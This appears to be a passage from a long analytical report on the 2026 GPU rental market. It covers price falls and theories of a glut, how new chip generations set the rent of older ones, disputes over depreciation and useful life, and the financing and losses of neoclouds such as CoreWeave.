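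Ornn's index had also fallen sharply in May 2026, when its H200 price went from $7 to about $4 in three weeks. BeInCrypto's *Nvidia's Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper* discussed whether this was bad news for Nvidia's shares. By 24 November the price had recovered most of that loss, even after the new fall. Prices for different chips also moved in different directions in late November. In the week to the 28th, the B300's implied rental price fell 5.7% to $10.85, while the B200's rose 4.7% to $9.52 and the prices of both Hopper chips rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

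### Is it a glut?

The case for a glut is mainly that a lot of supply is coming. Besides the 300 megawatts from Asia, SemiAnalysis lists more than 600 megawatts that Nvidia is helping smaller clouds such as Firmus and SharonAI bring online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts, enough for about 1.4 million Blackwell chips, although it will keep many of them for its own use. Most of SpaceX's leases are short, and Nvidia's next generation of chips arrives in large numbers in 2027, so SpaceX has good reason to find tenants quickly, even at lower prices.

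Burry thought the fall had only just begun. The Information also reported that demand was weaker because AI companies faced higher borrowing costs and couldn't get data centres finished in time to install more chips. Brokers' accounts of start-ups subletting servers they don't need suggest weaker demand too.

JPMorgan estimated in June that industry-wide shipments of AI chips would rise 43%, from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Shipments were already on course to rise 61% in 2026, yet rents soared that year. For the extra chips to cause a glut, growth in demand would have to slow considerably.

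Falling rents can also reduce future supply. On 1 December Maixinlin, a Chinese maker of aircraft parts that had moved into GPU rental, cancelled an 890 million yuan order for 128 AI servers, as 钛媒体 reported in *一张显卡两周跌4000块，算力租赁的“房东”们被套住了*. It had signed in June, when prices were high, and the supplier kept missing delivery dates. The formal reason was late delivery, but by then expected rents had fallen so far that the servers would have been a bad investment even if they had arrived.

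### Or a thin market that began to work again?

SemiAnalysis attributes the fall in its price figures to the return of a working market for short contracts, not to weaker demand. For most of 2026, it argues, there was hardly a working market for contracts shorter than three years. AI labs and hyperscalers could borrow easily, so they took almost all new capacity on five-year contracts. The few remaining short-term deals were made at distorted prices, often by customers who had no alternative. In November enough capacity came up for rent that buyers could bargain again, and prices were based on many real trades instead of very few. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports that by early December a buyer could reserve 20,000 GB300s for delivery from February 2027.

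The SpaceX cut fits this explanation well. A customer who pays $15 for a GPU when a large tenant pays about $11 is paying extra because GPUs are scarce, and that premium disappears first when more GPUs become available. SemiAnalysis is a broker, so it benefits when people believe the market is working. A bigger problem is that a glut would also start with more chips on offer, more deals and lower prices.

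### Or two markets?

Musk explains this as a split in the market. On 28 November he wrote on X that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, that tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, some significantly, and that SpaceX's average rent was rising. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) notes that this doesn't mean every large deployment costs more, since the price depends on the connections as well as the size. Musk gave much the same answer after SemiAnalysis published its November figures, according to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026).

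Few sites can provide the tightly connected clusters that large training runs need, whereas inference can run on much smaller groups of GPUs almost anywhere. China's experience shows that data centres in one part of a market can sit idle while customers wait for capacity in another.

But Musk is both a landlord and a buyer in this market. He gains as a landlord if labs believe that large clusters will cost more next year. In early December, SpaceX was looking for GB300s that were already running, to handle Grok's inference so that its Colossus 2 data centre could be used mainly for training. He therefore benefits from cheap inference capacity and from the belief that its sellers have to accept lower prices. His urgent search is also evidence that usable chips were still scarce for at least one large company.

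The published prices don't yet show the split between large and small clusters. SpaceX's small customers used to pay much more than its large ones, but after the cut they paid about the same. Rents for large clusters may have kept rising since then, but the contracts aren't public. SpaceX's average price is weak evidence, because the mix of clusters it rents out may have changed. The offer of 20,000 GB300s also weakens Musk's case, since the price of a cluster four times the size of his dividing line was negotiable.

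### What would settle it

Utilisation is the most useful figure. If the market has only become more liquid, neoclouds should be renting out nearly all their GPUs at the lower prices. In a glut, the share they rent out would fall along with the price. If Musk is right, small clusters would have idle chips and large ones wouldn't, so the figure would have to be broken down by cluster size. It must also count GPUs with a paying tenant, not how hard the chips are working, or it will mislead as the Chinese figures do. A common substitute is the vacancy rate of North American data centres, which 郭 puts at only 1%, but that measures unused space in buildings, which a neocloud can fill with servers that nobody rents.

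Renewals will give some early evidence. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the fixed terms of some of its contracts with SpaceX end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic rented more than 220,000 GPUs in SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in 2026. If it gives up the 50,000 H200s and rents more Blackwells, it is upgrading. If it starts returning Blackwells too, one of the largest buyers either needs less computing or has found it elsewhere.

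The Information describes "a sudden overhang of supply". The most useful evidence of a glut would be a count of servers that have power and are ready to use but still have no tenant after a month or two. Servers waiting for a building or a grid connection don't compete for customers yet. The 50,000 H200s are a convenient test because their number, price and starting date are all known. If SpaceX finds tenants for them at about $5 early in 2027, there is still plenty of demand for a chip two generations behind the newest. If it has to cut the price to $3, the shortage that held up the price of old chips in 2026 has probably ended.

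## How new chip generations change the price of old ones

When SpaceX offers its 50,000 H200s to new customers in early 2027, those customers will also be comparing prices for Blackwell chips, and some will be comparing prices for Rubin. A customer who can use any of these will rent whichever finishes the job most cheaply. The rent of the newest chip therefore limits what owners can charge for older ones.

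### The substitution rule

Suppose a B200 rents for $6.00 an hour and does three times the work of an H100. A job that takes one hour on the B200 takes three on the H100, so the customer will pay at most $2.00 an hour for the H100. At $2.50 the job would cost $7.50, and the customer would move to the B200. At $1.50 it would cost $4.50, and customers would crowd onto H100s until the price rose. If the new chip does k times the work of the old one, then

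**price of the old chip = price of the new chip ÷ k**

This substitution rule applies only when customers can rent either chip. If every B200 is already rented, a team with a deadline might pay $3.00 for an H100 rather than wait.

### How much better is the new chip?

The value of k depends on the job, so you can't look it up on a specification sheet. SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, InferenceX, measures how many tokens each chip produces when running the same model. A GPU produces fewer tokens in total when each user gets a faster answer, so a fair comparison holds the speed per user constant.

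The table combines these measurements with Sarı's median posted prices for November 2026. InferenceX doesn't cover training, so the training figure is one Narahari takes from the cost-tracking company CloudZero. The table uses the B300's price in place of the GB300's.

| Job | Chips compared | k | Old chip's price by the rule | Old chip's posted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | B200 and H100 | about 2.5 | $3.20 | $3.92 |
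| Running Llama 3.3 70B | B200 and H200 | 2.0–2.1 | $3.87–3.97 | $4.61 |
| Running Llama 3.3 70B | B200 and H100 | 3.5–4.4 | $1.81–2.26 | $3.92 |
| Running gpt-oss 120B | B200 and H100 | 5.7–6.6 | $1.21–1.41 | $3.92 |
| Running DeepSeek R1 | GB300 and H200 | 5.6–7.3 | $1.28–1.67 | $4.61 |
| Running DeepSeek R1 | GB300 and H100 | 12–36 | $0.26–0.79 | $3.92 |

Memory explains much of the spread. DeepSeek R1 has about 670 billion weights, or about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. Eight H100s hold only 640 gigabytes, so the model needs a second server, and the connection between servers is slower than the connections within one. Eight H200s hold 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the whole model, and the GB300's advantage over them shrinks to about six or seven times.

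The 12–36 figure probably exaggerates the GB300's lead. In some setups, some GPUs read the prompt and others write the answer, and SemiAnalysis then divides the output by the number of GPUs doing one of those stages instead of by the total. Nvidia also lent SemiAnalysis some of the machines.

Even two chips of the same generation can differ widely. In SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, a GPU in a 72-GPU rack produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens as a B200 in an ordinary eight-GPU server. But a rack isn't always better. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares chips that have to give every user 200 tokens a second. With the Qwen3.5 model, tokens from a GB300 rack cost 5.6 times as much as tokens from a B200 in a test with long prompts and short answers, but about half as much in a test based on AI agents' work.

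H100s and H200s rent for more than the rule's limit in every row of the table, which again suggests smaller jobs or a shortage of Blackwells.

There is another way to check the rule. If it held exactly, a token would cost the same on every chip. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* calculated the cost of a million output tokens at rents on 1 September 2026, assuming the chips were always busy:

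| Chip | Llama 2 70B | gpt-oss 120B |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.28 | $0.12 |
| H100 | $0.26 | $0.27 |
| H200 | $0.32 | $0.35 |
| B200 | $0.16 | $0.15 |

Running Llama costs about the same on the three older chips, as the rule predicts, and about half as much on the B200. Running gpt-oss is cheapest on the six-year-old A100. That model is sparse, meaning it uses only about 5 billion of its weights for each token, so it may not need a powerful chip. The A100's results are the least reliable in the table, though, because Ornn estimated the one for Llama, and the gpt-oss figures for the A100 and H100 come from outside tests with different software. Ornn, a GPU exchange, also benefits when people believe old chips are worth renting.

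### Reading the gap between generations

The B200's premium over the H200 shrank to $0.28 in November 2025 and was back at $1.80 by late April 2026. A gap in dollars grows when all prices rise proportionally, so the increase doesn't by itself show that customers had moved on to bigger models that need newer chips. If the B200 always rents for twice as much as the H200, a rise in its price from $3.00 to $6.00 widens the gap from $1.50 to $3.00, even if customers' work hasn't changed.

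The ratio of the two prices is a better guide. In late April the B200 cost $4.95 and the H200 about $3.15, a ratio of 1.57. In November the ratio was probably below 1.2, since a gap of $0.28 gives 1.16 even if the B200 cost only $2.00. So the ratio rose, but in April it was still well below 2.0, the B200's measured advantage on Llama. Anyone running that model on H200s then could have cut the bill by more than a fifth by switching to B200s, if any were available.

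A higher ratio could mean that the customers at the margin were running larger models. It could also mean that the autumn's surplus of B200s had gone, or that better software had raised k. A comparison of the two Hopper chips helps a little here. The H200 has 76% more memory than the H100 and is otherwise much the same, so if memory-hungry work were driving prices, the H200 should have gained on the H100 as well. Between August and November 2026, the B200's median posted price went from 1.39 to 1.73 times the H200's, but the H200's fell from 1.32 to 1.18 times the H100's. That looks more like a shortage of Blackwells than a shift to bigger models, at least for those months. (The set of providers behind the medians also changed, from 69 to 75.)

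### What old chips sell for

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a 128-GPU cluster entirely from second-hand parts and ran it for a year. They used V100s, which Nvidia launched in 2017, two generations before the H100. They paid around $200 a card in 2024. By March 2026 the same card sold for $60 in bulk, 99.4% below its launch price of $10,000. The price of the 40-gigabyte A100 had fallen 84.2%, from $12,000 to $1,900.

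They then fitted a curve to each chip's prices:

price = launch price × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

Here t is the chip's age in months, and τ is the age at which 37% of the launch price is left. If β is above 1, the decline speeds up with age. For the V100 they found τ = 48.3 and β = 2.43, and for the A100 τ = 61.7 and β = 4.66. They counted the V100's age from May 2018, a year after its launch, so the table adds that year back. The curves give these shares of the launch price, next to an accounting schedule that writes off the same amount every year for six years:

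| Age | Six-year schedule | V100 curve | A100 curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 50% | 83% | 92% |
| 4 years | 33% | 61% | 73% |
| 5 years | 17% | 37% | 42% |
| 6 years | 0% | 18% | 13% |

The A100's price had fallen 84.2% by the time the chip was 70 months old, while a six-year depreciation schedule would have written off 97% by then. At every age in the table, the V100 also kept more of its price than it would have under that schedule.

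I wouldn't trust the top row much, though.

Cao and colleagues found resale prices only for cards at least three or four years old, when data centres start getting rid of them, so the early part of each curve is extrapolation.

The starting date matters even more. The curves start at a chip's launch, while a company's accounts start on the day it bought the chip. IntuitionLabs puts the price of an A100 at about $10,000 in 2023. A buyer who paid that and could resell it for $1,900 in March 2026 had lost 81% in roughly three years, while a six-year depreciation schedule would have written off about half. But Cao and colleagues also list a second-hand A100 at $5,800, presumably the 80-gigabyte version, and at that price the loss is only 42%.

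Resale prices for the H100 are even less clear. IntuitionLabs found one report of used units at $6,000 to $15,000 and a 2026 survey that put them at $15,000 to $28,000. Those ranges could support almost any view of how fast the chip is losing value.

### Why rents and resale prices disagree

The evidence from rents is more favorable. In October 2026 the venture firm a16z, which invests in AI, compared Ornn's rental prices with a straight-line decline over six years. Every GPU model rented for more than the line implied, by between 9% and 143%. But a16z acknowledged that the A100 and H100 had spent more of their lives below the line than above it. Most of the recovery has come since April 2026. Ornn found a similar pattern for the A100, whose rent rose 20% between March and September while the share of listed A100s that were rented rose from 74% to 90%.

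A chip's resale price can fall while its rent holds steady, because rent pays for an hour of use and the resale price pays for all the hours the chip has left. For example, if a chip earns $10,000 a year after running costs for exactly six years and then becomes worthless, a buyer ignoring interest would pay $60,000 for it on the first day and $10,000 at the start of the sixth year, an 83% drop with no change in rent.

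*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts the A100's current rent at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and the cash cost of running it at about $0.40. At $1.30 an hour and 70% utilisation, the card earns about $5,500 a year after running costs, so one bought for $1,900 would pay for itself in about four months. If that return were easy to get, buyers would bid up the price of used A100s.

But a bare card can't be rented out until it has a server, a network, and space in a data centre with power. In the V100 cluster, the GPUs made up only about $7,700 of the $22,000 replacement cost. Some renters want the 80-gigabyte version, so the $1,900 card may also earn less than $1.30.

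The chips that earn the best rents rarely reach the second-hand market. Owners seldom move a rack once they have installed it, and loan agreements restrict CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale from selling their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *The Second Contract*). For these chips, the best evidence of value is the price of the next rental contract. IntuitionLabs relays a report that CoreWeave renewed H100 contracts from 2022 at 95% of the original price. Cape Fear Advisors recommends checking how closely the two parties to any such renewal are connected, since Microsoft provided 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and also competes with it.

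### The useful-life dispute

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, which accountants call the chip's useful life. A $40,000 chip adds $6,667 a year to expenses over six years, or $13,333 a year over three. The company spends the same cash either way, but the longer life makes profits look higher in the early years.

In November 2025 Michael Burry accused the big technology companies of overstating the useful lives of their chips, which he called "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. The companies were depreciating them over five or six years, but he thought the chips would be obsolete in two or three. He estimated that the largest companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

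*Mind The GAAP Again* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, traces this complaint to an article in *The Economist* a couple of months earlier and draws a comparison with Bitcoin miners, who write off their machines over five years. According to Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation*, *The Economist* had warned that the big technology companies could lose a combined $2 trillion to $4 trillion in value if their servers lasted one to two years.

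According to Blockworks' *Friday charts*, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that the A100s Nvidia had shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation. The A100 was actually five and a half years old at the time. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* quoted a neocloud executive who called the sceptics "completely wrong" and said his company still had working GPUs that it had already written off in full. In November 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that software keeps old hardware productive for longer. But Amazon had already cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, and SiliconANGLE found that Nebius and Lambda assumed shorter lives than the six years CoreWeave used.

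Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, argues that a working chip doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the chip was a good investment. One of his tests is replacement value, the cost of buying the same computing power today. The substitution rule gives a rough figure for it. A B200 costs about $56,000 once it is in a server, according to IntuitionLabs. Replacing an H100's work would then cost $22,400 if the B200 does 2.5 times as much work in training, or $12,700 if it does 4.4 times as much when running a mid-sized model. An H100 that cost $40,000 three years ago has a book value of $20,000 under a six-year depreciation schedule, which is about right for a chip used in training and too high for one running a mid-sized model.

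Zeoli thinks a six-year life is reasonable but objects to straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount each year. He estimates that an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023 earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. Equal annual charges therefore overstate profit in the early years and understate it later. A method called sum-of-years-digits fits better. For a six-year life, it adds the digits 6 through 1 to get 21, then charges 6/21 of the purchase price in the first year (about $11,400), falling to 1/21 in the last (about $1,900).

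The errors would cancel out for a company that buys the same number of chips every year, because it would own as many old chips as new ones. But the largest companies' fleets are growing fast. Zeoli calculates that straight-line depreciation equals 40% of a fleet's net cash if the fleet isn't growing and 31% if it grows by 50% a year. So these companies' profit margins could drop by nine points just because they stopped expanding.

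The 2026 rents are evidence against Burry's shorter estimate, since H100s bought in 2023 are now about three years old and earn far more than they cost to run. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, concluded from rental data that Burry seemed to have been wrong, but left a bigger question open. Those H100s are an easy case because, on Zeoli's figures, they had earned $65,000 each in three years and would have paid for themselves even if they were now worthless. Burry's $176 billion covers the years to 2028, so it mostly concerns newer chips that owners bought at higher prices. Rents from a year of shortage can't show what those chips will earn when they are five years old.

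### Wearing out and falling behind

Part of the debate is whether GPUs physically last that long. The software engineer Goedecke traced a popular claim that they die within one to three years to a pseudonymous post quoting an anonymous source. Meta recorded 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused 220 of them, or about nine a year for every 100 GPUs, but most such faults need only a restart.

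Operators replace far fewer cards. According to Zeoli, the operators of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year, though the H100 rate is based on only two replaced cards in 146 days. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s for five and a half years at over 80% utilisation, and only 0.4% of them ever had a serious memory error.

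Old GPUs usually leave service while they still work. Google was due to shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after launch. Microsoft retired its V100s after eight years, a month after Nvidia dropped the chip from new versions of its software. Electricity costs also count against old chips. Cao and colleagues found that their V100s used far more energy per token than modern hardware, so they could compete on cost only where power was cheap.

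The substitution rule gives an estimate of how close the H100 is to being obsolete, meaning that its rent no longer covers its running costs. SemiAnalysis' token costs imply that a large cloud company pays about $1.73 an hour to own and run a B200. If B200s became plentiful enough to rent at that price, an H100 running Llama would be worth $0.39 to $0.49 an hour, roughly Zeoli's $0.40 running cost. An H100 used for training would still be worth about $0.69, so the chip could be obsolete for running Llama but still worth renting out for training.

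Owners with limited power might scrap old chips sooner. InferenceX's figures imply that a megawatt runs about 730 H100s or 585 B200s. At November's posted prices and 70% utilisation, switching to B200s would bring in an extra $11 million a year per megawatt, but the new chips would cost about $33 million. The switch would pay for itself in three years, or about two if the owner could sell the H100s for $15,000 each. It isn't clearly worthwhile, particularly with Rubin on the way.

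### What Rubin would test

Rubin's advantage also varies by job. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) tested engineering samples on DeepSeek R1 and measured five times the performance per dollar of a GB200 rack and 5.4 times the performance per megawatt. CoreWeave measured ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports up to 30 times the GB300's work per watt on recorded coding-agent sessions. Nvidia and CoreWeave both have a commercial interest in high figures, but Rubin's software is young, and its results may improve as Blackwell's did, by a great deal, after launch.

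Morgan Stanley estimates that a 72-GPU Rubin rack costs about $7.8 million, against $3.99 million for a 72-GPU Blackwell GB300 rack. At those prices, a Rubin GPU costs about twice as much as a Blackwell, so if it does five times the work per dollar, it does about ten times the work. If a Rubin GPU rented for $20 an hour, a Blackwell would be worth only $2 an hour for that kind of job, a far bigger fall than any in November 2026.

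That would happen only if customers could get Rubins. Hopper rents fell as Blackwell arrived in 2025 but recovered in 2026, partly because the biggest companies had already ordered most of the Blackwells. If those companies also take most of the Rubins, the main effect on everyone else may come from the Blackwells they stop renting.

The ratio of H100 to B200 rental prices would be more useful to watch than either price in dollars, since a general shortage can hold up both. In November 2026, an H100 cost 49% as much to rent as a B200. If Blackwell chips such as the B200 become easy to rent and the ratio drops towards 25%, most H100 renters were using the older chip only because they couldn't get anything better. If the ratio stays near 49%, they probably have jobs that suit the H100.

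If the curve that Cao and colleagues fitted is right, a 40-gigabyte A100 will sell for about $180 in May 2027, less than a tenth of its price in March 2026. But CoreWeave's A100 customers have signed contracts that run into 2029.

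## How neoclouds make and lose money

Neoclouds pay for GPUs upfront, mostly with borrowed money, and earn it back over several years. When a customer signs a contract with CoreWeave into 2029, CoreWeave gets years of rent and can borrow against the contract. Neoclouds' profits therefore depend on interest rates and contract lengths as well as rental prices, and their lenders strongly influence how many GPUs reach the market.

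*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) identifies buildings and equipment as a cloud company's most important cost, ahead of software, security and electricity. CFi.CN's *Neocloud高杠杆扩张期 靠长协与GPU抵押续命* (2026), a summary of broker research, gives rough proportions for neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius. Of every $100 in revenue, they have $40 to $60 left after day-to-day costs such as power and staff. Depreciation takes about $50 and interest another $20, so they lose between $10 and $30.

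### The break-even price

A neocloud breaks even when the rent covers both the equipment and the cost of running it:

**break-even price = yearly capital cost ÷ hours rented per year + running cost per rented hour**

The yearly capital cost works like a mortgage payment. It is the equal annual sum that repays the purchase price P, with interest at rate i, over the n years that the chip earns money:

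yearly capital cost = P × i ÷ (1 − (1 + i)^(−n))

If a neocloud borrows $40,000 at 12% interest to buy an H100 and its share of the server and network, repaying the loan over five years costs $11,096 a year. If customers rent the chip 85% of the time, or 7,446 hours a year, that comes to $1.49 per rented hour. Repaying the loan over three years costs $16,654 a year, or $2.24 per rented hour.

The $40,000 is probably a little low. *Collateralized Chip Obligations (CCOs)* (lesbarclays, 2026) gives $35,000 to $40,000 for a new H100, and Cheah put the cost of buying and installing one at $50,000. The extra $10,000 would add 37 cents an hour over five years.

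The running costs from earlier in this report were 19 cents an hour for electricity, 17 cents for upkeep and 29 cents for data-centre space. The owner pays for upkeep and space even when the chip is idle, so at 85% utilisation the three add 73 cents to each rented hour. The table shows how the full break-even price changes with the interest rate, the utilisation and the number of years the chip earns:

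| Interest rate | Share of hours rented | Chip earns for five years | Chip earns for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 85% | $2.04 | $2.78 |
| 12% | 85% | $2.22 | $2.97 |
| 15% | 85% | $2.33 | $3.08 |
| 12% | 60% | $3.07 | $4.13 |

The interest rate matters least. Raising it from 7% to 15% adds about 30 cents, while shortening the chip's life by two years adds about 75 cents and dropping to 60% utilisation adds 85 cents.

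At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour, a newly bought H100 would have only just covered its costs over five years if customers kept it busy. Dylan Patel estimates a much lower cost of $1.40 an hour for a large operator, probably because the biggest buyers pay less for chips, power and credit.

Because the profit is so thin, small changes in cost have a large effect on it. In the model of a cluster in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), raising the cost of funding from 5.62% to 10% cuts the pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%.

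Delays are expensive too, because a neocloud starts paying interest when the servers arrive but earns no rent until they are running. Research summarised by CFi.CN found that a one-quarter delay could push a project's return below the cost of its funding. In November 2025, CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year because an outside developer was late with a data centre (Fortune, 2025). The customer agreed to extend the contract, so CoreWeave kept the contract's full value but had to wait for the money.

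### Borrowing against chips and contracts

CoreWeave took out the loan that started the GPU-backed lending market in August 2023. According to Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral*, it borrowed $2.3 billion, roughly 70 cents for every dollar of H100 servers. A neocloud usually borrows through a separate company that owns a pool of GPUs, and also assigns its customers' contracts to the lenders. The customers' payments repay the loan, and if the customers don't pay, the lenders can take the chips.

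With a five-year contract from a hyperscaler, a neocloud can borrow 70% to 80% of a cluster's value, or $28,000 to $32,000 on a $40,000 GPU. The chips alone would support a smaller loan. lesbarclays puts the value of an H100 in an orderly sale, which takes one to three months, at $20,000 to $25,000. A lender who advances 50% to 60% of that would lend $10,000 to $15,000 per chip.

The contract has to be take-or-pay, meaning the tenant owes the rent whether or not it uses the chips. A start-up that sublets its spare capacity still owes the full rent. In *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, Faisal (2026) relays a broker's account of one start-up that was subletting even though its AI business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month.

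Lenders use the debt service coverage ratio to decide how much to lend. This is the cash a project generates divided by the interest and principal it owes, and lenders want it to be at least 1.3. Suppose a customer signs for five years at $1.70 an hour and the GPU costs 65 cents an hour to run. That leaves $1.05 an hour, or about $9,200 a year. Dividing by 1.3 gives about $7,080 a year for the lender, enough to repay a $29,900 loan over five years at 5.9% interest. The loan would cover 75% of the GPU's upfront cost.

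If the rent were 15% lower and running costs stayed the same, the loan would shrink to about $22,600, or 57% of the cost. The neocloud would have to find another $7,300 per GPU from shareholders, customers or more expensive lenders. A modest fall in rents can therefore stop new clusters from going ahead.

The interest rate a neocloud pays depends largely on its customer's credit rating. Nishball and colleagues found that CoreWeave paid 5.9% on a loan with Meta's backing when Meta itself paid about 5.0%, so lenders charged only 0.9 points for the risk that CoreWeave would fail to deliver. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, which depend on the company's own ability to pay, yielded about 10%. Data Gravity reports that CoreWeave pays 2.25 points over the benchmark rate when its customer is a hyperscaler and 4.5 to 5.5 points over it when the customer has weaker credit, on much the same hardware.

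Lenders also like long contracts because they don't want to guess what a used GPU will be worth. For the same reason, 9fin explains, the loans are usually fully amortising, so the borrower repays all the principal in instalments and owes no large sum at the end. But CoreWeave's newest loan of this type, for $2.6 billion, runs for about five years and is backed by customer contracts that average about three, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). If CoreWeave draws the full amount and repays it in equal instalments, it will still owe about $1.15 billion when the average contract ends, and will have to pay that from whatever the chips rent for in 2029.

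Customers also finance neoclouds by paying in advance. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results. In the summer of 2026, some neoclouds demanded the full rent for a one-year contract upfront, which could pay for the cluster before it was built.

All of this depends on very few customers. CoreWeave relies on Microsoft, and Powerloom's *The First Fissures* reports that one of its loans depends on a long-term contract with OpenAI. Data Gravity points out that the parties sharing the risk all depend on demand for AI, though the risk looks well spread because customers prepay, lenders fund the middle, and Nvidia and Google increasingly insure against the worst case.

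### CoreWeave's accounts

CoreWeave's revenue has nearly tripled in a year, and its losses have grown faster:

| | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.37 billion | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Net interest | $310 million | $640 million | $846 million |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| Net loss | $110 million | $626 million | $709 million |
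| Contracted future revenue | over $55 billion | $104 billion | $132.5 billion |

The 2025 column combines CoreWeave (2025) with the comparisons in Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026). The middle column comes from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s Backlog Reaches About $104 Billion as Interest Expense Hits $640 Million* (2026).

CoreWeave made an operating profit of $207 million in the latest quarter, after depreciation but before interest. Its interest bill was about four times that. The company owed $46.9 billion at the end of September, so it was paying roughly 7% a year in interest.

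One analyst called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business". A kinder interpretation is that it is spending heavily to grow. At the end of September it had a little over 1.7 gigawatts of power in use and contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts, so some of its debt presumably paid for equipment that wasn't yet bringing in revenue. It expects to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, about three times its revenue.

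CoreWeave expects to end 2026 with revenue running at $20 billion to $21 billion a year and interest at about $1.1 billion a quarter, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). To break even at that size, it would need an operating margin of about 21%, compared with just under 6% in the third quarter. Nishball and colleagues' model suggests that a single cluster with a good tenant can make money after interest, so a margin like that is possible, but CoreWeave would have to stop adding costs ahead of revenue.

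The accounts also give a rough idea of the rent CoreWeave receives. It had about 1.6 gigawatts in use on average and earned around $9 million a year per megawatt, slightly below the $10 million to $15 million that Patel considers typical. If all of its GPUs were Blackwells, with 480 per megawatt, it would have earned about $2.20 per GPU-hour. Sarı's median posted price for a B200 in November was $7.99. CoreWeave's older chips and idle capacity explain some of the gap, but much of it must come from large customers who signed at low prices before the shortage.

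### Nebius and SpaceX

Borrowing was hard in the autumn of 2026, even for a neocloud that could raise its prices. Second Order's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reports that Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi in October, while the market for risky corporate bonds was effectively shut. Nebius raised its posted rates by about a fifth that same month. A company that borrows for one year to buy equipment that earns for five has to find a new lender long before the equipment has paid for itself.

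SpaceX has the opposite arrangement, with strong credit and short commitments. Its deal with Google covers about 110,000 GPUs from June 2026 to June 2029 and is worth about $30 billion, or roughly $10.40 per GPU-hour. But Parekh notes that either side can end SpaceX's contracts with Google and Anthropic on 90 days' notice, so after any initial fixed period, Google is committed to only about $2.5 billion at a time.

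A neocloud would struggle to borrow against a promise like that. SpaceX can, because lenders can look to its rocket launches and Starlink satellite service for repayment. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) quotes Musk as saying that SpaceX had raised $40 billion of debt for GPUs. SpaceX gets much higher rents than CoreWeave, partly because it signed during the shortage and partly because Google has the right to leave.

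### Cheap credit

Loose lending can lower rental prices without any change in AI. In the small model earlier in this report, if demand for tokens has an elasticity of 1, adding 10% more GPUs lowers the rent by 9%. The drop is the same whether owners built the extra clusters because customers were waiting or because loans were easy to get.

Data center developers could borrow easily at the end of 2025. Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) quotes two private lenders who said that some borrowers wanted loans for more than the full cost of a project. One borrower had asked for 150% of the cost, arguing that the building would be worth more once it was earning rent. A developer with none of its own money at stake has less reason to worry about finding tenants.

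Nvidia's guarantees have a similar effect on supply. In the programme that Nishball and colleagues describe, Nvidia promises to rent a neocloud's GPUs at an agreed minimum price, usually for six years. If the neocloud finds customers who pay more, Nvidia takes a share of the excess. In one of their examples, the guaranteed price is $3.68 an hour and the neocloud rents out GB300s at $6.75 in the first year. Nvidia takes 40% of the $3.07 difference, or $1.23, and the neocloud keeps $5.52.

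On these assumptions the neocloud earns about 25% a year. Without the guarantee it would earn about 41%, but most lenders wouldn't fund it. If it can't find customers and has to rent to Nvidia, it makes nothing or loses a little, though it can still repay its loan. SemiAnalysis, which employs Nishball, advises GPU lenders for a fee, so it gains if this kind of lending grows.

If demand disappoints, a guarantee moves the loss from the neocloud to Nvidia, which would then have to use or sublet the GPUs. The largest guarantee so far covers $105 billion for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, in return for a promise to use only Nvidia equipment there. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in November that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of chips are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

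### Was the 2026 price rise a credit squeeze?

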